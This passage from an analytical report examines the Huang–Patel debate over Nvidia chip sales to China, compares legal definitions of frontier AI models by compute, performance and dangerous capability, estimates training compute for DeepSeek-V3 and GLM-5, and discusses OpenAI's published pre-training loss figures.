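The missing number matters a lot to Patel's main example. He wanted American laboratories to reach dangerous abilities first, but extra chips can help a Chinese laboratory without changing who gets there first. Huang came close to saying this when he stressed that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, was for the United States. This was probably his best reply, but it doesn't address how soon the Chinese laboratory would reach those abilities too, or how many copies of its model it could run.

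One of Huang's own figures makes the sales look more important than he intended. He said that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. China could still have passed his threshold if that is true. But if the American total is 100 units and China has 1, selling China one more unit doubles its compute, whereas the same sale adds only a tenth if China has 10, as Patel's ratio implies.

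The threshold claim was partly tested four months later. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then tested the model on flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

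Judged by this benchmark, Huang was right that a Chinese laboratory could train something like Mythos. But Patel had granted that one eventually would, and four months is longer than the month of repairs he had described. The scores don't show whose chips Z.ai used, how much it had learned from the outputs of American models, or how many copies of GLM-5.3 China could run.

### Barring the words

"Enough" was one of at least five terms whose meaning depended on who was speaking.

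| Term | Huang's sense | Patel's sense | Fact that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enough" | Enough compute to train one model like Mythos | No amount is enough, because more always helps | The FLOP Anthropic spent on Mythos, against what one Chinese laboratory can muster; the gain from a given number of extra chips |
| "Chips" | Everything China's chip industry makes, often by number | AI chips, by their total speed | China's yearly output of AI chips, multiplied by the speed of each |
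| "Capacity" | The means to train one model | The means to run millions of copies as well | How many copies of a given model China's chips can run at once |
| "Ahead" | Leading in every part of the industry, including chips | Reaching dangerous abilities first | The months between American and Chinese models with the same ability; the American share of chip sales |
| "Critical years" | The years in which the world's developers settle on one country's hardware | The next few years, when new models can attack software that nobody has repaired yet | How long repairs take; how long developers take to change hardware |

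Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and look for something the parties still disagree about. Without "enough", Huang could say that a Chinese laboratory can gather the FLOP that went into Mythos, and Patel had already granted that China could do so eventually. Patel could say that with more chips Chinese laboratories would train better models and run more copies. Huang resisted this for a while. When Patel said that better chips mean more compute, Huang replied that Nvidia's were better because they were easier to program. Then he conceded the point: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" Barring "enough" therefore removes almost all of the argument that took up most of the 37 minutes, leaving only the question of how long "eventually" is. Barring "capacity" also removes the dispute over that word, since Huang never claimed that China could run as many copies as America.

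Huang and Patel would still have disagreed if they had talked about total computing speed instead of "chips", because they differed on how much Chinese factories can produce. Huang didn't define "mainstream" chips, but the industry usually means older, simpler designs used in cars and appliances, and a country can make most of the world's supply of those without being able to train an AI model. Counting only AI chips doesn't settle the matter either. Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions", far more than Anthropic has, but that comparison counts slow and fast chips equally. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C was a half to a third as fast as Nvidia's H200, Huang replied that Chinese developers use twice as many. That makes up the difference if the 910C is half as fast, provided that Huawei can make that many. Huang also cited Huawei's record year, but that is weak evidence of chip output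 because the company also sells phones and network equipment. Outsiders have since tried to estimate how much Chinese factories can produce.

Huang's argument about energy has a problem here too. Cheap energy makes up for inefficient chips, because a developer can afford to run more of them, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. One would expect a country short of chips to have data centres with power but nothing inside them.

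Applying the test to "ahead" reveals the merely verbal agreement that Chalmers warned about. Both men said that the United States should be ahead. Patel meant that American labs should reach abilities like those of Mythos before Chinese labs do. Huang meant that the country should win every layer of what he calls a five-layer cake, from energy and chips up to applications, and he asked why Patel was "so fixated" on AI models and on "that one company". Huang has also used "behind" in another sense. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* discusses his earlier remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disputed. By Huang's account, China is only slightly behind in its ability to make chips, but America has a hundred times as much compute. Both statements can be true, but a listener who heard only one could easily get the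 wrong idea about the other.

Huang also adopted Patel's term "critical years". When Patel said the next few years were critical because of what models would be able to do to software, Huang answered that in that case the world had better build its AI on American technology during those years. Patel was predicting how long attackers would keep an advantage, and Huang was predicting how fast engineers would form habits. Both predictions could be true. A listener commenting at the Dwarkesh Podcast thought Patel's case worked only if the next few years really are critical, and that Huang was right if the window lasts decades. How long the window lasts is a factual question, so defining the term would not settle it.

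### What they still disagreed about

Patel asked why Huang assumed that Huawei would exactly replace any compute that Nvidia didn't ship. Huang said that China's chip industry was gigantic. Much of the case on both sides depends on the answer, as a little algebra brings out. Suppose Nvidia sells China an amount of compute N, and each unit displaces a fraction d of a unit that Huawei would otherwise have sold. Then

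extra compute for China = N × (1 − d), and sales lost by Huawei = N × d.

Suppose Nvidia sells China a million chips' worth of compute, and d is the share that replaces Huawei chips. If d is 1, China gains no extra compute and Huawei loses a million chips' worth of sales, which is the best case for Huang. If d is 0, China gains the full amount and Huawei loses nothing. If d is a quarter, China gains 750,000 chips' worth of compute and Huawei loses 250,000 chips' worth of sales. The harm that worried Patel and the benefit that Huang promised therefore both depend on d, which neither man tried to estimate.

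Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI every week, in effect puts d near zero for now in his annotated commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He argues that Nvidia and Huawei can both sell every chip they make, so each Nvidia chip sold to China is one an American buyer would have taken. This seems right while the shortage lasts, but it applies less to the 2030s. Huang fears that guaranteed customers will let Huawei grow, and a ban that gives Huawei no extra sales this year could still lead it to build factories it wouldn't have built if it had to compete with Nvidia. Mowshowitz answers that Beijing wants its own chip industry badly enough to step in whenever Nvidia's sales threaten Huawei, so American sales will continue only while they don't harm Huawei.

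Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if Washington let it compete and that China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." The two claims are consistent as an account of what Chinese buyers prefer, since buyers could prefer Nvidia's chips but settle for Huawei's. Huang's reply doesn't show that they could get as many Huawei chips as they want.

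They also disagreed about whether sales create lasting dependence. Huang argued that they do, citing how long older designs such as x86, the family of processors found in most PCs, have lasted. He thinks the same holds for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese rivals from taking over, and that Anthropic runs its models on three makes of chip. Huang replied that a computing system is not a car, and that running models on several makes of chip had taken a lot of work.

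Each man's answer about how easily models move between chips creates a problem for the rest of his case. If they move as easily as Patel says, Chinese laboratories can switch to Huawei's chips, and controls on Nvidia's lose some of their force. Huang suggests that those laboratories could combine Huawei chips and carry on as before, but that can't be quite so simple if models are as hard to move as he says. It would help to know how much slower a model designed for Nvidia's chips runs on Huawei's, and how many months of engineering it takes to close the gap, but neither man had those figures to hand.

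The history of the Chinese market doesn't settle whether dependence on American chips gives America leverage. Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China* quotes Huang saying that the company's share there fell from 95 percent to zero, after Washington banned its best chips and Beijing warned state-linked firms not to buy from it. He has since said that conceding the market "has already largely backfired", according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*. Beijing's warning, like its limits on the H200, suggests that dependence gives America little hold over the Chinese government. Chinese engineers had no say in either government's restrictions, so dependence may still give America a hold over them.

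Even if they had settled all this, Huang and Patel might have weighed the results differently. Huang asked why one layer of the American industry should lose a whole market for the benefit of another, and Patel asked whether the commercial benefit was worth the risk. But Huang also said that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China at all times, and Patel hadn't committed to a ban, so the policies they would accept may have been closer than they seemed in the debate.

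### How commentators scored it

Three well-known newsletter writers judged the exchange, and all of them thought Patel argued better. Mowshowitz complained that Huang contradicted himself on many points. Some of his examples are real contradictions, such as claiming both a surplus of chips and empty data centres. Others only seem contradictory, because America can be so far ahead in compute that a few sales don't matter much to its lead and still lose something valuable if Nvidia loses the Chinese market. Mowshowitz also thinks that even a tenfold American advantage refutes the claim that China has all the compute it needs, but a ratio can't refute that without a figure for how much China needs.

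Mowshowitz's harshest conclusion is that Huang cares only about selling chips, and would welcome China building the world's best model so long as it ran best on Nvidia's hardware. Huang did call it good news when a model runs best on American technology. But when Patel asked about Chinese companies getting the next Mythos first, on Nvidia hardware, Huang answered, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." That answer may have been easy to give, but it contradicts the view Mowshowitz attributes to him.

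Noah Smith, an economics writer, called Huang's argument that China already has enough compute "not coherent" in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026). He asked why AI companies pay Nvidia enough to earn it up to $120 billion a year in profit if a pile of old, cheap chips will do. He also noted that Huang himself had described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute". This is a strong objection to the idea that Nvidia's chips make no difference, but calling the argument incoherent goes a bit too far. A firm can be able to do a job with bad tools and still pay a great deal for good ones, and a laboratory can have enough compute for one Mythos but too little for everything else it wants to do. Huang's threshold claim is coherent, but it doesn't establish how much more China could do with better chips.

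In ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Jordan Schneider disputes the threshold itself. He sees nothing special about armed forces that would make more compute useless to them past some point. He adds that developers need compute to discover the algorithms that Huang says make up for the lack of it. The second point is more damaging, because it removes Huang's main reason for thinking that a chip shortage hardly matters. Schneider thinks Huang stretched the truth most about how many chips China can make.

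Schneider also found hacking a less convincing example than Patel did. He wrote that a software advantage fades quickly because the other side can disconnect its important networks from the internet, and that no future Mythos will keep the Strait of Hormuz open. If so, being first matters, but perhaps not for long. He also wondered whether chip sales were a distraction from controls on chipmaking machines, where he thinks Washington has more power and has done almost nothing.

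The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them favour the controls. Smith had argued in January that the controls were working. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who agrees that Huang argued badly but regrets a "monoculture" in which young researchers can hardly be taken seriously unless they support controls. He also quotes Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI. Krishnan claimed that he could predict anyone's reaction to the interview from whether they expect the leading laboratories to build AI that matches or surpasses people within a few years. The dispute over "critical years" is about the same question. Mowshowitz concedes that this expectation matters a lot, but thinks Huang's case fails even for someone who doesn't share it.

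### Whether money explains it

Many listeners thought vocabulary had nothing to do with the disagreement. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, wrote that Huang kept repeating himself "because his paycheck depends on not hearing the other side". Alec Stapp, another of the people Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Huang had answered a question about compute with China's share of the world's chips. Stapp said that compute is measured in FLOP and that Huang "definitely knows" this. On his reading, Huang used the two senses of "chips" as a tactic.

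The argument continued after Patel replaced "enough" with "more", which suggests that the wording was not the whole problem. Huang accepted that sales would give China compute, asked "So what?" and returned to his point that America was losing the market. The transcript doesn't show whether he had already settled on his conclusion and was looking for a way to defend it, or sincerely believed that the market matters more than the compute.

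Evidence from outside the interview is mixed on whether commercial interest drove Huang's position. Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, which would presumably gain from sales to China, yet he rejects Huang's case. A financial stake therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with Huang, though an investor is under much less pressure than a chief executive who has to answer for the company's sales. Nvidia also didn't badly need the money. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that revenue for the quarter ending in October more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion, and that the company's forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing in China. If commercial interest was driving Huang, he was probably concerned about later years, when Huawei might compete with Nvidia everywhere, which is more or less the argument he made openly.

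Huang's commercial motive could also explain almost anything he might have said, so it can't be used to work out which of his statements are false. In July, when a cheap and excellent Chinese model called Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, he defended it in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, saying "Free AI should be great for hardware." He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone, which would sell chips as well. But if he had called for a ban on Chinese models, a cynic could have said that he was protecting his American customers.

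Huang's commercial interest and the vagueness of the word "enough" probably both played a part. Because he sells chips, Huang has a reason to interpret "enough" as a threshold, since in that sense he can say that China has enough without lying. The word is vague enough that he could do this for half an hour without anyone noticing. Schneider adds that Huang also had to avoid upsetting investors, China and President Trump, each of whom would have disliked some candid answers.

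A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that Patel could have clarified Huang's position by asking whether he believed that selling Nvidia chips wouldn't speed up Chinese AI, because China's own factories would otherwise fill the gap. If Huang had said yes, they could have argued about the factories, and if he had said no, he would have had to defend the sales even though they sped up Chinese AI. Patel tried something similar near the end, when he set the benefits aside and asked whether Huang would acknowledge a potential downside. Huang replied by describing the downside of not selling.

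## How laws and institutions define a frontier model

Huang and Patel didn't need to define a frontier model, because nobody doubted that Mythos was one. Lawmakers do, because their definition determines which companies must comply. Existing definitions use four kinds of test: whether a model's training compute reaches a fixed threshold, how its compute compares with that of the largest model so far, how close it comes to the best available performance, and whether it can do something dangerous. The same Chinese model can correctly be classed as a frontier model under one definition and not under another.

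### A fixed amount of compute

Legislators have mostly set the threshold at a fixed number of operations. Of the five texts that come up often, only the two state laws define the term "frontier model".

| Text | What it defines | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | "Dual-use foundation model" | Reporting duty above 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
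| AI Act (EU, 2024) | "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (US, January 2025) | Closed models whose weights need an export licence | Above 10^26 operations | BIS never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | "Frontier model" | Above 10^26 operations | In force since January 1, 2026 |
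| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, amended 2026) | "Frontier model" | Above 10^26 operations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it did. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

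The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier provisions in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, closely track the state laws, so California's approach may become national.

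California defines a frontier model solely by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations. A model that beat every other model in the world after 9 × 10^25 operations of training would not qualify. This is a strict form of Bridgman's idea that a concept is defined by how it is measured, and it has the weakness his critics pointed out, that the measurement can never be wrong. But the legislators also used "frontier" in its ordinary sense. In the act's findings they wrote of wanting to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", an instruction that makes sense only if "frontier" has a meaning apart from the threshold.

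The department can't change the number itself. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation and raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million a year to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Most of the act's duties apply only to these large developers, so a small company could train a frontier model without being subject to them.

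The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models with systemic risk by their capabilities and uses compute as a first test. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP must presume that its model has them, but it can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act's preamble also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the California definition doesn't mention.

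President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model by whether it could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The 10^26 figure was a provisional threshold for reporting to the government, and the Commerce Department could replace it. A much lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold applied only to closed models, since anyone can already download open-weight ones.

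Some legislators have used spending thresholds alongside compute thresholds or in place of them. The original RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

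The original RAISE Act also counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, which would have included a small Chinese model distilled from a big American one. The 2026 amendment removed this provision, so such a model now qualifies only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The change matters for the argument about China because Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to distillation.

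People can disagree about which models exceed a threshold even when it is a fixed number. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model exceeds the law's threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside analysts who thought a few models had passed it by October 2025. Brookings is almost certainly wrong about the distance, since outside estimates put Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, as early as 2023. But companies rarely publish their training compute, so the analysts may have overestimated it. Anthropic has since said that most of the models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26, and it has proposed a threshold of 10^25.

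### Compute relative to the largest model

A fixed threshold catches more models every year if developers keep making their training runs bigger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many more. They fitted their forecasting model to data on 296 AI models from 2017 to 2023, taken from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release, and that developers would keep dividing this training compute between large and small models as they had before. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

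In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. A forecast from that month put the totals at about 165 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. A rule with a 10^26 threshold, which would have covered two models in April 2025, would then cover dozens, many of them far behind the best.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves. If a frontier model is any model whose training took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new frontier models a year through 2028, with no clear upward trend. The number stays steady because the threshold rises as fast as the models grow. They put the growth of training runs at four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, even the record holder drops below a tenth of the new record after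 t years, where

4.5^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years.

These forecasts count models, but a law could cover quite a different number. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in China, while the rules might also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch AI's database leaves out less notable models, which probably makes the counts too low. But if leading developers can stay below 10^26, as Anthropic's statement suggests, the forecast for that threshold may be too high.

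None of the laws in the table uses a moving threshold, probably because one would be hard to apply in advance and to verify. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. A company doesn't know how much compute its rivals are using, so it can't tell in advance whether its model will reach a tenth of the record. One enormous secret training run could also remove every other company's models from the frontier without outsiders knowing.

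### Performance relative to the best models

Two definitions that have no legal force classify models by performance rather than by an input such as compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, requires a frontier model to be general-purpose and to outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and offers a similar one, under which a general-purpose model or system must score "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across many benchmarks.

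Brundage and colleagues think their definition differs from the Forum's mainly by including systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. The definitions' treatment of unreleased models may matter more now that companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Suppose a laboratory finishes an exceptionally capable model and doesn't release it for 14 months. The Forum's definition doesn't take that model into account, because nobody has deployed it widely. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, if "state-of-the-art" includes unreleased models, a rival model well ahead of everything on the market could still be more than a year behind, and so not at the frontier.

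Under both definitions, a model can be behind the best one and still count as a frontier model. A Chinese laboratory that always trailed the best American one by eleven months would make only frontier models. Two people could therefore look at the same scores and say, respectively, that China is nearly a year behind and that it has reached the frontier.

The faster AI progresses, the further such a model can fall behind the best one. If the best model scores 100 on some test today and the best one a year ago scored 60, a model needs only 60 to qualify, but it would need 98 if last year's best had scored 98. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. When progress is fast, as it was in 2026, the label covers models that differ enormously in ability.

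They prefer performance because it is closer to what people care about, but they concede that compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They give pre-training compute as an example of a bad proxy. Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and early rules relied on the compute used for it. Since then, reinforcement learning and inference, the computation a model does while answering, have become more important. California's definition counts compute used for reinforcement learning but not for inference, although the same model can score much better with more time for each question. A performance test measures this difference, provided the tester reports how much compute the model used.

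A performance test can also miss specialised systems. A model for designing proteins might be dangerous yet fail most tests of general knowledge. Brundage and colleagues exclude such systems from their definition but suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

### Dangerous capability

AI companies already use thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company lists abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each ability. It then tests each new model, and if the model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The frameworks classify models by these dangerous abilities and mostly don't define which models are frontier models.

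SB 53 uses both approaches. The compute threshold determines which models the law covers, and each large developer must then publish a framework with its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. This spares legislators from defining dangerous hacking ability but leaves much of the definition to the companies, so two companies could test the same model and classify it differently. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies often set very high levels for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about their safeguards.

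The closest thing to a current federal definition also depends on capability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, directs officials to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how good a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order sets no numerical threshold for capability, doesn't define the broader term "frontier model", and rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

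Keeping a threshold secret prevents developers from training a model to score just below it, but also makes the threshold useless in a public argument. The government could test any Chinese model whose weights are available for download, and might conclude that it was a covered frontier model, but nobody outside the government could check the result or apply the same test to another model.

China's main binding rules on generative AI don't define a frontier model. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to services offered to the public in China, with extra duties for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A small chatbot with a large audience can therefore face more duties than a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that resembles American companies'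 frameworks, but it isn't a regulation.

### Estimating training compute

To apply the compute definitions, an outsider needs an estimate of a model's training compute. The usual one needs only two published figures. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, predicting the next one takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working backwards through the layers, to find how to change the parameters in each and how much of the error to pass to the layer before, takes about 4 more per parameter. So for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data,

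training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

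Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the European threshold.

DeepSeek also reported the time its chips spent on pre-training, which provides a check. It used about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800s, the modified chips that BIS restricted in 2023. At a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, they could have done at most 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The estimate therefore implies that they ran at about a third of that speed, which is plausible. (The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle faster.)

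For a 2026 model, take GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February, six months before the GLM-5.3 that worried security researchers. It has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. More importantly, these figures leave out reinforcement learning and other later training. The omission hardly matters for California's threshold, since GLM-5 would need nearly 15 times as much compute to pass it. But GLM-5 would pass the European threshold if everything else the Act counts added 46 percent to its compute figure, which is quite possible.

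Estimates like these are much harder to make for the best American models. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues note in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) that developers mostly don't disclose how many parameters frontier models have. Chinese companies publish these figures more often, because they release more of their best models as open weights. So the public can often tell whether a Chinese model exceeds a compute threshold, but has to guess for the American model people compare it with.

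### Three models under the four definitions

The table applies each definition to DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Claude Mythos Preview as they stood when their developers announced them.

| Definition | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | GLM-5 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute, 10^26 | No | No | Unknown |
| Fixed compute, 10^25 | No | Borderline | Very probably |
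| Relative compute, a tenth of the largest run | No | No | Probably |
| Relative performance, 12 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capability | Almost certainly not | Not established | Yes, for hacking |

The answers on relative compute for the Chinese models don't depend on the exact size of the largest training run. Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25, so DeepSeek-V3 needed at least a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24, and it fell short. By April 2025 at least one run had passed 10^26, according to the estimates that Kumar and Manning used, so GLM-5 needed more than 10^25. Its pre-training didn't reach that, and the largest runs were probably well above 10^26 by then. Anthropic hasn't published a compute figure for Mythos Preview, so the answers on compute for that model are guesses.

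All three qualify easily on performance. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed roughly as well as the best American models of mid-2024, which put it ahead of any model that had been in wide use for a year. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5 came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the Forum's definition leaves a wide margin for error.

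The two Chinese examples support the claim that China has no frontier models if "frontier" refers to compute, but contradict it if it refers to performance. Chalmers's test would end this dispute, since both sides could accept that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold and that GLM-5 beat every model that was widely used a year earlier.

Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on the date, so a claim that "China has frontier models" can become false without any change in the models. DeepSeek-V3 is no longer a frontier model under any of these definitions, because many older models now outperform it. GLM-5 is now borderline, because it was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which turned one year old in November 2026.

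A definition based on dangerous capability classifies models differently. Nobody has shown that GLM-5 could hack as well as Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's engine. If hacking ability makes a model a frontier model, a Chinese company had probably built one by August 2026. GLM-5.3 still wouldn't be a frontier model under California law if its training took only a few times as much compute as GLM-5's.

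### Why a regulator and an export-control analyst may want different definitions

A developer needs to know before it trains a model whether it will have to write a safety framework, and an official needs to be able to check this without running hundreds of tests. A fixed compute threshold meets the first need well, but it meets the second only if developers disclose their compute or let someone inspect their records.

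The regulator can also tolerate some mistakes. Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how willing they are to accept needless audits of safe systems or missed audits of dangerous ones. Covering too many models does little harm if the only consequence is publishing some documents, but it would do more harm if the duties grew. In autumn 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a panel whose recommendations include mandatory independent audits and a power for state officials to order the emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies frontier policies should cover as one of the main choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

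An analyst of export controls wants to know how Chinese models compare with American ones and how much chips affect the difference. She can't learn either from California's threshold. She has no reason to care how easily a company can comply, and she can test a model once it is released. Suppose a Chinese laboratory passes 10^26 operations in 2028, when the largest American training run uses 10^28. By California's definition, China would have reached the frontier, although its model used about a hundredth of the compute of the American one and might be years behind it. If a Chinese laboratory instead found a way to match the best American models with 5 × 10^25 operations, its model would not count as a frontier model.

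Compute definitions also come close to assuming the answer to her main question. Chips supply compute, so if a frontier model is one that needed a great deal of compute, a country short of chips will tend to have few frontier models, whatever its models can do. The claim that chip controls keep China away from the frontier then becomes nearly true by definition. Under a performance definition, it could turn out to be false, because a laboratory might make up for missing chips with better methods or by distilling other companies' models.

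Compute is still the right measure for some questions, such as whether a particular laboratory has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations within three months. If the concern is attacks on American networks, it is more useful to ask what a model can break into and how many copies China can run. A model that is good at breaking into networks could still be a threat even if it is mediocre at everything else.

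## What developers' own data say about compute and capability

In late November and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published internal measurements of a kind that American developers usually keep secret. The companies were debating how to slow AI development, but their figures are also relevant to the dispute over selling chips to China because they separate three things that people often treat as one: how much compute a developer used to build a model, how well the model predicts text, and how much the finished product can do.

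### Loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. To measure it, OpenAI runs a base model, which has finished pre-training but not the later stages, on text it has never seen, in this case some of the company's own code. For each token, the researchers record the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of −log p over the text.

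If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 percent. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40 percent, and a recent model's loss of 0.76 to 47 percent. These seemingly small gains came with new abilities, according to Pachocki: the first model could hold a fluent conversation, the second could reason usefully step by step, and the third began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none will cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

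In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, did not accelerate nearly as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which affects benchmark scores but not loss.

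The acceleration may have a fairly ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research and spare compute at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the work. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

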